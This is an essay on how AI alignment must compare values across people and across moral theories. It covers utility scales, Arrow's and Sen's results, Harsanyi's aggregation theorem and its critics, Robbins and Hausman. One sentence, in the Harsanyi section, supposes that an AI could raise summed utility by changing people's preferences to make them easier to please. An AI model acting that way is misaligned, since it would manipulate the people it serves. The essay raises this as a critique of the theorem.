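# Comparing Values Across People and Moral Theories in AI Alignment

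## What has to be compared, and why preferences carry no common unit

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. The simplest cases involve one person and one system. When a system serves many people, what helps one user may harm another, and the designers need some way to weigh the gain against the loss. An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person's gain, loss or level of wellbeing is larger or smaller than another's. Designers who are unsure which moral theory is right face a similar problem. They need an intertheoretic comparison, which is a claim that the stakes of a choice are higher under one moral theory than under another.

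Economists have disputed interpersonal comparisons since at least 1932, when Lionel Robbins published an influential attack on them. Philosophers took up intertheoretic comparisons much later. Both disputes bear on systems already in use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. It combines many raters' judgements into one score, which gives each rater's preferences some weight, whether or not anyone chose that weight.

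### Ana, Ben and three policies

Suppose Ana and Ben share an AI assistant at work, and it must follow one of three policies. Policy A puts Ana's requests first, policy B divides the assistant's time between Ana and Ben, and policy C puts Ben's requests first. A utility function describes each person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes that person prefers. Ana's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 4 and 5. An obvious rule is to add the two people's utilities for each policy and choose the policy with the highest sum.

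| | A | B | C | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 0 | |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 5 | |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 5 | A |
| Sum with Ben's numbers doubled | 10 | 13 | 10 | B |
| Sum with Ben's numbers times ten | 10 | 45 | 50 | C |

Ben's preferences are the same in every row. He likes C best and A least, and he would take and refuse the same gambles whichever set of numbers represents his preferences. Multiplying his numbers by any positive k gives A a score of 10, B a score of 5 + 4k and C a score of 5k. Policy A wins when k is below 1.25, B wins between 1.25 and 5, and C wins above 5. The assistant's choice therefore depends on k, which can't be determined from Ana's preferences or Ben's.

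### What the numbers mean

Whether we can multiply Ben's numbers without misdescribing him depends on what kind of scale they are on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve all their information. Mohs hardness is an ordinal scale. Topaz, at 8, scratches talc, at 1, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Length is a ratio scale. Its zero is fixed, so converting inches to centimetres only requires multiplying by 2.54, and a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. An interval scale, such as Celsius, falls between the two. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but differences on it can be compared. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals a rise from 20 to 30, but water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10, since the same temperatures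 in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

An ordinal utility function, which only ranks outcomes, is enough for choices without risk. Choices under risk also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, as an example in the encyclopedia entry shows. Someone going for a walk faces a 60% chance of rain. She gives 10 to walking dry without an umbrella, 5 to walking dry with one and 0 to getting wet. Expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is then 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. If she instead gives these outcomes 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so she should leave it.

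John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that information about the gaps can come from a person's preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with given probabilities. They set four conditions on these preferences. The person can rank any two lotteries. The rankings contain no cycles. For any lottery that ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. Mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function such that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

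The proof works by constructing the function. For Ben, we can assign 0 to his worst policy, A, and 5 to his best, C, though both numbers are arbitrary. We then ask him what chance of C, with A as the alternative, would be exactly as good to him as getting B for certain. He answers 80%, so B gets 0.8 × 5 = 4. If we had assigned 50 to C, the same answer would have put B at 40. Ben's answer shows only that B lies four fifths of the way up from A to C.

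Ben's utilities therefore form an interval scale, meaning that any positive affine transformation, u′ = au + b with a > 0, represents his preferences equally well. Adding 100 to each of Ben's numbers raises every sum by 100, so the choice of b doesn't affect how the options rank when utilities are added. The ranking can depend on a, which is the k of the example.

Comparisons of gains make sense within one life, and *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) explains how they show up in behaviour. Saying that Ben gains more in going from A to B than from B to C means that he prefers B for certain to a coin toss between A and C. No such test compares his gains with Ana's. Each person's choices among lotteries reveal only the proportions of that person's own scale, and nobody's preferences span both scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens assuming that one person's 10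 equals another's to treating an A in differential equations as equivalent to an A in basket weaving.

In *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a set of slides for a Harvard course, Kopec and Wang argue that the utility functions of people with different preferences, unlike temperature scales, defy any simple conversion. We can tell that 68 degrees Fahrenheit equals 20 degrees Celsius because both thermometers can go into the same glass of water. The slides quote computer scientists for whom the existence of comparable utilities "is rarely disputed", and an economist who calls such comparisons scientifically impossible. The disciplines probably disagree partly because computer scientists often build a common unit into the model. In a typical problem about where to site a facility, each resident's disutility is the distance to it, measured in miles for everyone. The slides' own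 classroom exercise does something similar by having students score four snacks with numbers that must add up to 1. This is a normalisation, a rule that puts several utility functions on one scale, and it needs its own justification.

None of this proves that comparison is impossible. *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) observes that the question of comparison does not arise in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of personal preference, because nothing in that theory depends on comparing people. Other information might still settle the question. People compare one another constantly, and Harsanyi holds that although these judgements are often mistaken, that does not make them meaningless.

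A separate objection would apply even if Ana and Ben had a common unit. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both argued that utilities derived from lotteries merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Ben's 80% may mean that B is nearly as good for him as C, or that B is a modest compromise and he hates taking chances. Harsanyi rejected the objection, but it has some force against anyone who wants to infer wellbeing directly from a utility function.

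### Levels and gains

Adding utilities requires unit comparability, meaning that gains and losses can be compared between people, though levels cannot. Other rules, of which Rawls's maximin principle is the best known, require level comparability, meaning that we can say who is better off but not by how much. Under the version of maximin that uses utilities, the assistant chooses the policy under which the worse-off person does best. Its choice depends on where each person's zero is set, which is arbitrary, just as the choice based on the sum depends on the arbitrary unit. On the original numbers, the lower figure is 0 under A, 4 under B and 0 under C, so the assistant picks B. Adding 100 to Ben's numbers did not change which policy had the highest sum, but it makes Ana the worse-off person under every policy, so under maximin the assistant now picks A. If the 100 is added to Ana's numbers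 instead, it picks C.

Everyday comparisons between people are mostly about who would gain more. In Harsanyi's example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The ticket owner can answer without deciding which friend has the better life.

Comparisons of levels can also determine how gains compare. Suppose we could establish that Ana under A is exactly as well off as Ben under C, and that Ana under C is exactly as well off as Ben under A. Ana's gain of 10 points would then equal Ben's gain of 5, so his numbers would need doubling, and B would win. Harsanyi argues more generally that anyone who treats utility as an interval scale and accepts comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of gains. Fixing the unit takes two matched pairs, so the argument would fail for two people whose levels never overlapped. Someone who treats utility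 as merely ordinal can compare levels without comparing gains. Theorems by Arrow and by Harsanyi show what a group decision can be based on in each of these situations.

### Two theories in place of two people

The same arithmetic applies when moral theories replace Ana and Ben. Suppose the assistant's developer once promised users that it would treat their requests in strict order of arrival. Policy A breaks the promise but does the most good overall, B mostly keeps it, and C keeps it but does far less good. The developer is undecided between an outcome theory, on which only the good done matters, and a promise theory, on which keeping one's word matters most. An option's choice-worthiness is how strong the reasons for it are, according to a given moral theory. The choice-worthiness of A, B and C is 10, 5 and 0 on the outcome theory, and 0, 4 and 5 on the promise theory. The developer has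 a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of one half in each theory.

A popular proposal is to multiply each theory's numbers by the developer's credence in that theory and add the results. That gives A 5, B 4.5 and C 2.5, so A wins. Doubling the promise theory's numbers makes B win with 6.5, and multiplying them by ten makes C win with 25. Neither change affects how each theory ranks the options or the proportions between the gaps. Credences can't determine which multiplier is right, because they measure how likely a theory is to be true, not how much is at stake if it is. Unless the developer is certain of the outcome theory, a large enough multiplier on the promise theory will make A lose.

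*Making decisions under moral uncertainty* describes what is missing as an "exchange rate" between the theories' units. Some theories have no units at all. A Kantian theory may hold that lying is worse than not lying but not how much worse, in which case the 0, 4 and 5 only rank the options. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore make the right way to decide depend on whether the theories only rank options, also measure how much better one option is than another, or measure it in a way that can be compared across theories.

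Comparing theories has the same form as comparing people, but the analogy fails in several places. Ana and Ben have experiences, and at least some facts about how a policy affects their stress, health and working day look like evidence about whose gain is larger. A theory has no experiences to investigate, so any exchange rate between the outcome theory and the promise theory has to come from the content of the theories or from a decision by the person who is uncertain.

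Ana and Ben also have interests and claims to fair treatment. Ben could complain if the assistant ignored him for a year because his numbers happened to be small, but the promise theory could not. This difference matters for any rule defended as giving everyone an equal say, because equality between persons is a moral ideal, while a theory that hardly anyone finds credible seems to deserve hardly any say. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes an imaginary parliament for decisions under moral uncertainty, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. Few people would accept a real parliament that weighted citizens' votes by how plausible someone found their views.

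People can also misreport their utilities. If Ana learns that the assistant adds up stated utilities, she has a reason to write 100 where she means 10. With moral theories, any such exaggeration would come from the person who writes down the numbers, who may favour one theory.

Moral theories also differ from people's preferences in that one of the theories may be true. Ana's and Ben's preferences are not rival hypotheses, and policy B gives each of them part of what they want. As a compromise between the theories, B is a hedge against uncertainty about which one is true. If the outcome theory is true, B falls short of the best option by half the range, and no one benefits from B also partly satisfying the promise theory.

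### Four things a system might compare

So far "utility" has meant preference, but the word has other uses, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick meant pleasure or happiness, most present-day decision theorists mean preference, and the philosopher John Broome takes utilities to measure how good outcomes objectively are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) makes similar distinctions for AI, between a system that follows the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, one that serves the person's wellbeing, and one that does what it morally ought to do. Weighing people against each other requires distinguishing four things.

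- Preference strength is how much a person wants something.
- Wellbeing is how well the person's life goes for that person.
- A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it strongly.
- Choice-worthiness belongs to options, and always according to some moral theory.

Suppose a housing association's AI assistant can pay for only one repair this month. Ana, a cellist, wants her practice room soundproofed and would give up ten weekends to get it. Ben's heating has failed, and the cold is bad for his lungs, but he expects little after years in cold flats and would give up only one weekend. If weekends are a fair measure of preference strength, Ana's preference is stronger. Ben has the greater need and would very likely gain more wellbeing. If the repair would warm his flat by only a degree or two, Ana may gain more wellbeing than Ben, though he still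 has the greater need. Suppose also that the association promised Ana the work last year. The soundproofing is then more choice-worthy under a theory that gives priority to keeping promises, while repairing Ben's heating is more choice-worthy under one that gives priority to the worst off.

Ben's modest request is what philosophers call an adaptive preference. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have known little but misfortune become reconciled to deprivation more easily than others do. A system that measured only how much people want things would treat this resignation as contentment. Gabriel adds that people also want things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction, and that some of their preferences are malicious or concern how other people live. Asking what people would want if they were informed and rational removes some of these errors, but a well-informed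 person can still want to hurt somebody.

These are good reasons to look beyond preferences, but they do not provide a common unit. Gabriel notes that a system aligned with people's interests would still need a way to manage trade-offs between the interests of different people. Comparing moral theories can also depend on first comparing people. A theory on which the association should maximise total wellbeing cannot assign choice-worthiness to either repair until someone has compared Ana's gain with Ben's. Only then can anyone ask how the theory's verdict weighs against the promise.

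## What a group decision can rest on with and without comparisons

Ana and Ben's assistant could try to avoid comparing them by using only each person's ranking of the policies. The obvious method is to hold a vote on each pair of policies, but Ana and Ben disagree about every pair, so every vote is a tie. Adding voters doesn't always help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a case that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century, in which three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another.

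In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. He looked for rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and in their standard form his conditions are these:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- Its output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
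- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and three options.

The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, rules out some natural ways of inferring strength of preference from a ranking. In a Borda count with four options, each voter's favourite gets 4 points, the next 3, and so on. If one voter ranks the options ABCD and two rank them BACD, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Independence forbids this reversal because all three voters still rank A and B as they did before. A voter who wants A to win could also bring this about by misreporting her ranking.

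A designer who knows something about users' preferences in advance can drop the first condition instead. The three policies can be placed on a line from most to least favourable to Ana. In a larger office, everyone might have a favourite point on such a line and like policies less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise majority voting among an odd number of such people never produces a cycle, and that the median voter's favourite wins. Majority voting needs no comparison between people, but it also ignores how much is at stake for each of them, so three users who barely care would outvote two who care a great deal, if such a comparison makes sense.

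Arrow left out such information on purpose. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's.

### What each kind of comparison makes possible

Amartya Sen reopened the question in 1970 by letting rules use utility functions instead of bare rankings. Interval-scale utilities contain more information than rankings, but if we can't compare people, independence prevents a rule from using the extra information. Ben's utilities place B four fifths of the way up from A to C, but a rule can't use A when it ranks B against C. That leaves only his 4 for B and 5 for C, and a change of unit and zero can turn these into 0 and 100, or any other two numbers in the same order. The rule can therefore use only the fact that Ben prefers C to B. The same is true for every person and every pair, so the rule is back to using rankings, and Arrow's theorem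 applies.

Sen specified which changes to the numbers carry no information and required that these changes not affect the group ranking. If we can't compare Ana's unit with Ben's, doubling Ben's numbers must not change the group ranking, so we can't rank options by the sum of utilities. When we can compare more, fewer changes are uninformative, so more rules meet the requirement. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980) identified many of these rules. The table below assumes Arrow's conditions and anonymity, which means that the group ranking doesn't depend on which person has which utilities.

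| What we can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people (rankings only) | Any increasing function, a different one for each person | None |
| Nothing between people (interval scales) | A new unit and zero for each person | None |
| Levels | Any increasing function, the same one for everybody | Maximin, leximin, and other rules based on positions |
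| Units | One new unit for everybody, a new zero for each person | The sum |
| Levels and units | One new unit and one new zero for everybody | The sum, maximin, leximin, and mixtures of these concerns |
| Ratios within each person's positive utilities | A new unit for each person, zeros fixed | The product |
| Ratios between people as well | One new unit for everybody, zeros fixed | All the rules above, and others |

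Level comparability does not allow adding, because taking the square root of every number can change which option has the highest sum. Ana's 10, 5 and 0 become about 3.2, 2.2 and 0, and Ben's 0, 4 and 5 become 0, 2 and about 2.2. The rankings and the facts about who is better off than whom stay the same, but the sum now picks B, with about 4.2, instead of A. Maximin picks B before and after the change.

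Maximin leaves A and C tied, since someone gets 0 under each. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person under each option. On the original numbers, it ranks A above C because Ana's 10 under A is more than Ben's 5 under C. But level comparability also allows rules based only on the best-off person or only on the person in the middle, so choosing maximin or leximin over these takes a further moral premise.

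Grading is a practical middle-person method. Voters grade each option, say from excellent to terrible, and the options rank by their median grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of voters is odd, and Arrow acknowledged the possibility late in life. Grading works only if people mean roughly the same thing by the grades. If their thresholds for "good" can differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Shared meanings for grades therefore look like another form of level comparability.

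If we can compare both levels and units of utility across people, we can combine concern for the total with concern for equality. One such rule takes the average utility and subtracts a quarter of the gap between the best-off and worst-off person. If Ana's and Ben's original numbers are comparable, A scores 2.5, B scores 4.25 and C scores 1.25 under this rule.

The product is unusual because it needs no common unit. On the original numbers the products are 0, 20 and 0, so B wins, and multiplying Ben's numbers by ten only changes the 20 to 200. The product treats equal percentage changes as equal, and percentages don't depend on the unit. They do depend on where zero is, so adding 100 to Ben's numbers changes the products to 1,000, 520 and 0, and A wins. Anyone who uses the product therefore has to say what zero stands for. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, it is what each party gets if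 bargaining fails.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, build these results into a definition of alignment. They call an agent that makes decisions for a society aligned if it always maximises expected social welfare, with future welfare discounted. The formula for social welfare depends on what can be compared, so the definition is incomplete until someone settles that. They also note that having everyone report utilities between the same two bounds does not make the reports comparable.

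The formula also affects how much the agent has to find out. Suppose it polls 1,000 people out of a million about a policy, and utilities run from 0 to 1. By Berdoz and Wattenhofer's bounds, the chance that the sample's average is off by 0.05 or more is below 1.4%. There is almost no guarantee that the sample's minimum is close to the population's, because the worst-off person has only a 0.1% chance of being polled. So maximin can require a much larger sample than the sum does, even though it may need less information from the utility scale.

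None of these theorems establishes what we can in fact compare. Caradonna and Raines (2026) report in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that this is a common criticism of Sen's approach. They derive the sum from their own common unit and Arrow's other conditions.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, John Harsanyi derived a sum of individual utilities without assuming any comparisons between people, by considering how a group should rank lotteries. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with three assumptions. The first two are that each person's ranking of lotteries meets the conditions of expected utility theory and that the group's ranking does too. The third is that the group respects unanimity. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also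 strictly prefers it, so does the group. It follows that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights.

In outline, the proof represents each lottery as a list of expected utilities, one for each person. With Ana's utility first, policy A is (10, 0), B is (5, 4) and C is (0, 5). Everyone is indifferent between two lotteries with the same list, so the group must be too. The group's utility for a lottery can therefore depend only on its list. A coin toss between A and C has the list (5, 2.5), halfway between theirs. Since the group also follows expected utility theory, its utility for the toss must be halfway between its utilities for A and C. The same holds for any two lotteries mixed in any proportion, and the only functions with this property are weighted sums plus a constant. Unanimity makes the weights positive. For example,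 Ana is indifferent between B and the toss, and Ben prefers B, so the group must prefer B, which requires Ben's weight to be positive.

Rules that are not weighted sums can go badly wrong. Add a policy D that gives Ana and Ben 1 each, and an assistant that maximises the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. It gives the toss between A and C a score of 0, because one of the two gets 0 either way, so it chooses D. Yet both Ana and Ben would rather have the toss, from which they expect 5 and 2.5. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, uses this kind of failure against people who would add a term for equality to an AI's utility function. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.)

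The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is k, the assistant can satisfy all three assumptions and choose A, B or C, depending on k. Harsanyi's result is sometimes written as an unweighted sum, but Greaves explains that this works only if we choose each person's scale so that it already includes their weight. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012, first published in 1991), Weymark therefore calls the rules "weighted utilitarian". Other theorists have added an anonymity axiom to make the weights equal, but equal weights don't determine the choice if we can still multiply Ben's numbers by ten.

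Harsanyi derives a weighted sum from interval-scale utilities, even though Sen showed that such utilities do not escape Arrow's theorem. The two results are compatible because Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences. It does not require the assistant to treat the next two users by the same rule, so the weights for Ana and Ben can be chosen on any basis. A designer who wants one rule for all users has to set weights for every pair, and Sen's result implies that the users' preferences can't determine those weights unless the rule violates independence, for example by depending on each person's best and worst options.

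Each of the three assumptions has critics, and the two about the group are more vulnerable. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to holding the group to expected utility theory. With k at 2, A and C both score 10, so a coin toss between them is as good as either. But the toss gives both Ana and Ben a chance, and many people would think it fairer than handing the assistant to one of them. A commenter on the forum post derives the same conflict from bargaining. One agent wants the universe made into paperclips and another wants staples, and if they fight, each has a 30% chance of getting its way. An AI that must leave neither worse off in expectation than a fight would may toss a coin but may not impose either outcome. It therefore has to prefer the toss to either outcome, which expected utility theory rules out.

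Unanimity is less compelling when people disagree about the odds. Suppose the assistant will follow A if Ana's project finishes first and C if Ben's does, and each of them is 90% sure of winning. Ana expects 9 from the race and Ben expects 4.5, so both prefer it to B. They can't both be right, and if the chances are even, the race is worth 5 to Ana, the same as B, and 2.5 to Ben, which is less than B. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. An AI could instead apply the unanimity condition to what people would want if they shared its estimate of the odds, though that estimate would then have to be right.

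The theorem also takes the population and its preferences as given. An AI that could change either might raise the sum by making people easier to please.

### Whether the sum is utilitarian

Sen and Weymark had a different objection, which applies even if we accept the assumptions and settle the weights. Utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing, whereas Harsanyi adds up utilities derived from preferences over lotteries. The option with the highest total utility may not have the highest total wellbeing. Suppose k is 2, so Ben's utilities in Ana's units are 0, 8 and 10. Suppose also that both dislike taking risks with their wellbeing, so that each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing.

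| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Ana's wellbeing | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Ben's wellbeing | 0 | 64 | 100 |
| Total wellbeing | 100 | 89 | 100 |

Harsanyi's sum ranks B first, even though B has the least total wellbeing. A group that follows Harsanyi's sum meets all three of his assumptions, but it is prioritarian about wellbeing, meaning that it gives a gain more weight the worse off the recipient is.

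Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal. Expected utility represents a person's preferences over lotteries, but so does its cube, or any other increasing function of it. We use expected utility because it conveniently lets us average over outcomes, which is not evidence that differences in expected utility measure gains in wellbeing.

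Harsanyi replied that if society ought always to choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of utilities, then it ought to act as good utilitarians would, and that Sen's refusal to call those utilities welfare only disguises this. This does not answer Sen, who was asking why those numbers should count as welfare. Greaves agrees that Harsanyi missed the point, but she defends his conclusion. Suppose someone with a stack of cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we know whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. Greaves suggests that before decision theory, talk of one gain in wellbeing being twice another was unclear in the same way. If so, there was no exact quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility, and he was entitled to give such talk a precise meaning.

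Greaves's argument seems to me to leave too much open for a designer, even if she is right about the word.

It shows at most that Harsanyi's definition is permissible, and in the table above the choice of definition moves B from first place to last. She also accepts that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum. John Broome and Mathias Risse reply differently, by appealing to the formal theory of measurement. Weymark grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think they answered the normative part of the objection.

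Most writers on the subject side with Sen and Weymark, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) note that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it.

### Rough comparisons

Comparability can also be a matter of degree. Sen suggested in 1970 that we might know only a range for the ratio between two people's units of welfare, which he called partial comparability. He proposed that the group should then rank one option above another only if its total welfare is higher at every ratio in that range.

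If one of Ben's units equals k of Ana's, A still beats B when k is below 1.25, B still beats C when k is below 5, and A beats C when k is below 2. If k could be any positive number, none of these comparisons is settled, because Ana and Ben disagree about every pair. If we know only that k lies between 1.5 and 4, B beats both A and C. We still can't rank A against C, so the group ranking is incomplete and violates Arrow's second condition, but the assistant only needs to know which policy is best.

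A less helpful estimate, between 1 and 2, rules out C and leaves A and B. B could fall short of A by at most 1 of Ana's units, if k is 1, whereas A could fall short of B by 3, if k is 2. A cautious designer might therefore pick B, although someone confident that k is close to 1 would pick A. With thousands of users, errors in the individual ratios will partly cancel out if they are unrelated to what people want. They won't cancel if, for example, the designer tends to underestimate the gains of users who favour C.

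The same method works for the outcome theory and the promise theory, except that each theory is also weighted by the developer's credence in it. At equal credences the thresholds are again 1.25 and 5. A developer with a credence of 0.2 in the promise theory and 0.8 in the outcome theory gives the promise theory a quarter of the outcome theory's weight, so the thresholds rise to 5 and 20. If the developer estimates that k is between 1.5 and 4, the method now leads to A instead of B.

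## Whether facts about people can settle comparisons between them

Those examples used stipulated values of k. A designer who wanted to estimate k would naturally start with what Ana and Ben choose, what they say, and how their faces and bodies react. Robbins (1932), in *The Significance of Economic Science*, denied that any such evidence could help.

Robbins attacked an argument for redistribution that, by his account, most English economists took for granted. The argument was that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. Transferring it from the rich man to the poor one therefore raises total utility, as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins accepted that an extra pound matters less to a person as that person's income rises, but he rejected the step from there to a comparison between two people.

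He asked how two observers could resolve a disagreement. If they disagree about whether Ana prefers A to B, they can ask her, or offer her both and watch which she chooses. But if they disagree about whether Ana gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than Ben gets from £2,000, asking may not settle it, because Ana and Ben may each claim to be more satisfied. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and neither Ana nor Ben can look into the other's mind.

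Robbins knew that people make these comparisons every day, but he thought they did so by convention. Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins argued that if a visitor from another civilisation claimed that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as a lower caste did, we could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. He thought equal treatment needed a moral or practical justification instead of a scientific one. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he wrote that the dispute had very slender practical implications.

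Some comparisons are hard to regard as conventions, such as the judgment that a healthy person among friends is better off than someone under torture. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, imagines Zara, whose family and friends are comfortable and safe, and Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his family and friends. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, treat such comparisons as data that a theory of wellbeing has to fit. In a companion paper, they observe that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference between them was larger than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child's life. This example compares differences in wellbeing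 as well as levels.

Robbins's standard of proof would also rule out the claim that Juan is suffering at all. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, connects the difficulty to the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can have objective knowledge of another person's mental states. A blood test doesn't measure pain either, but doctors don't conclude that their patients' pain is a convention. Anyone who infers from Juan's appearance and circumstances that he is suffering has already accepted the kind of evidence that Robbins excluded. This weakens Robbins's argument but doesn't provide a value for k. We can be certain that Zara is better off than Juan without knowing whether Ana gains more from policy A than Ben does from policy C.

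### Hausman's argument against preference satisfaction

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman located the trouble in a theory of wellbeing. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, Ana's life goes well to the extent that the world is as she prefers it to be, whether or not this gives her any feeling of satisfaction. Hausman's argument against the theory runs as follows:

1. If wellbeing is preference satisfaction, there is no ethically acceptable way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's.
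2. Morality requires such comparisons.
3. So wellbeing is not preference satisfaction.

The case for premise 1 starts from the idea that utility only indicates where an outcome stands in someone's ranking. To compare Ana with Ben, we would have to compare positions in two separate rankings. Counting places can't show that policy B satisfies them equally, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options. B is second of three for both, but if we split C into twenty versions that differ in some detail, Ana has twenty options below B and Ben has twenty above it. Once we include lotteries, each has infinitely many options above B and infinitely many below, so rankings alone let us match only the very top and the very bottom.

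If interval-scale utilities have an upper and a lower bound, they allow one more method, the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's best conceivable outcome a 1 and everyone's worst a 0. Hausman thinks that anyone who takes the preference-satisfaction theory literally must accept this rule. Two people at the bottom of their rankings have none of what they prefer, so neither can have less. Yet the rule implies that someone who is good at imagining bliss is worse off than someone in the same situation who can't imagine anything much better. Hausman blames the theory for this result, not the rule.

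Weintraub argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only option. A defender of the theory could also appeal to a richer kind of preference proposed by Harsanyi, which we discuss below. But Hausman's point about bare rankings still seems to hold, because Ana's ranking of the policies does not refer to Ben's.

Premise 2 is plausible for any morality that includes benevolence. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Donald gives $5 towards a mosquito net because he believes a child will gain far more from it than he loses. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes economists who follow Robbins and avoid such comparisons by recommending only changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. That policy gives the assistant no guidance, since Ana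 and Ben disagree about every pair of options. Bargaining and voting also avoid such comparisons and can settle more cases, but someone who relied on them alone could not explain why Donald's reason is a good one.

Weintraub also objects that if a conception of the good is untenable whenever it fails to support acceptable comparisons, as premise 2 requires, then other plausible conceptions may be untenable too. Suppose wellbeing consists of health, friendship, knowledge and freedom. If someone has more freedom than a friend but worse health, we need an index that combines the two to say who is better off. Pivato credits Kenneth Arrow with the observation that choosing this index is about as hard as comparing utilities. It is unclear why the same index should apply to two people with very different aims.

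The theories do not all fail to the same degree, though. If Zara has more of everything on the list than Juan, we don't need an index to conclude that she is better off. A theory that has only two separate rankings can't establish even that. Hausman's argument is therefore most convincing when it rests on the easy cases, because we have better reason to believe our judgments about them than any theory of wellbeing. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, argues similarly against ordinalism, the view that information about people's wellbeing can come only from their preferences. He holds that ordinalism rules out interpersonal comparisons and is therefore absurd.

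A designer can accept Hausman's conclusion and still treat preferences as evidence of wellbeing, much as a doctor treats a patient's complaints as evidence of illness. But the designer then has to say what wellbeing is.

### Comparing feelings

One answer is that wellbeing consists in how people feel. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), the economist A. C. Pigou used "utility" to mean satisfaction and warned that satisfaction is not always proportional to desire. Henry Sidgwick had already noted that how pleasant an experience is doesn't exactly match how strongly it moves someone to pursue it. Ng (1997) thinks economists went too far in giving up such subjective concepts. He would use preference and choice when these suffice and otherwise use feelings, including comparisons of feelings between people.

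Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in pleasurable experience, which gives them something to compare that preference theorists lack. Greaves and Lederman suggest that similarity of brain states could ground the comparisons. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, examines how far such evidence could go by imagining far better evidence than anyone has. Even a complete record of people's preferences, including those among lotteries, would not be enough to settle the comparisons.

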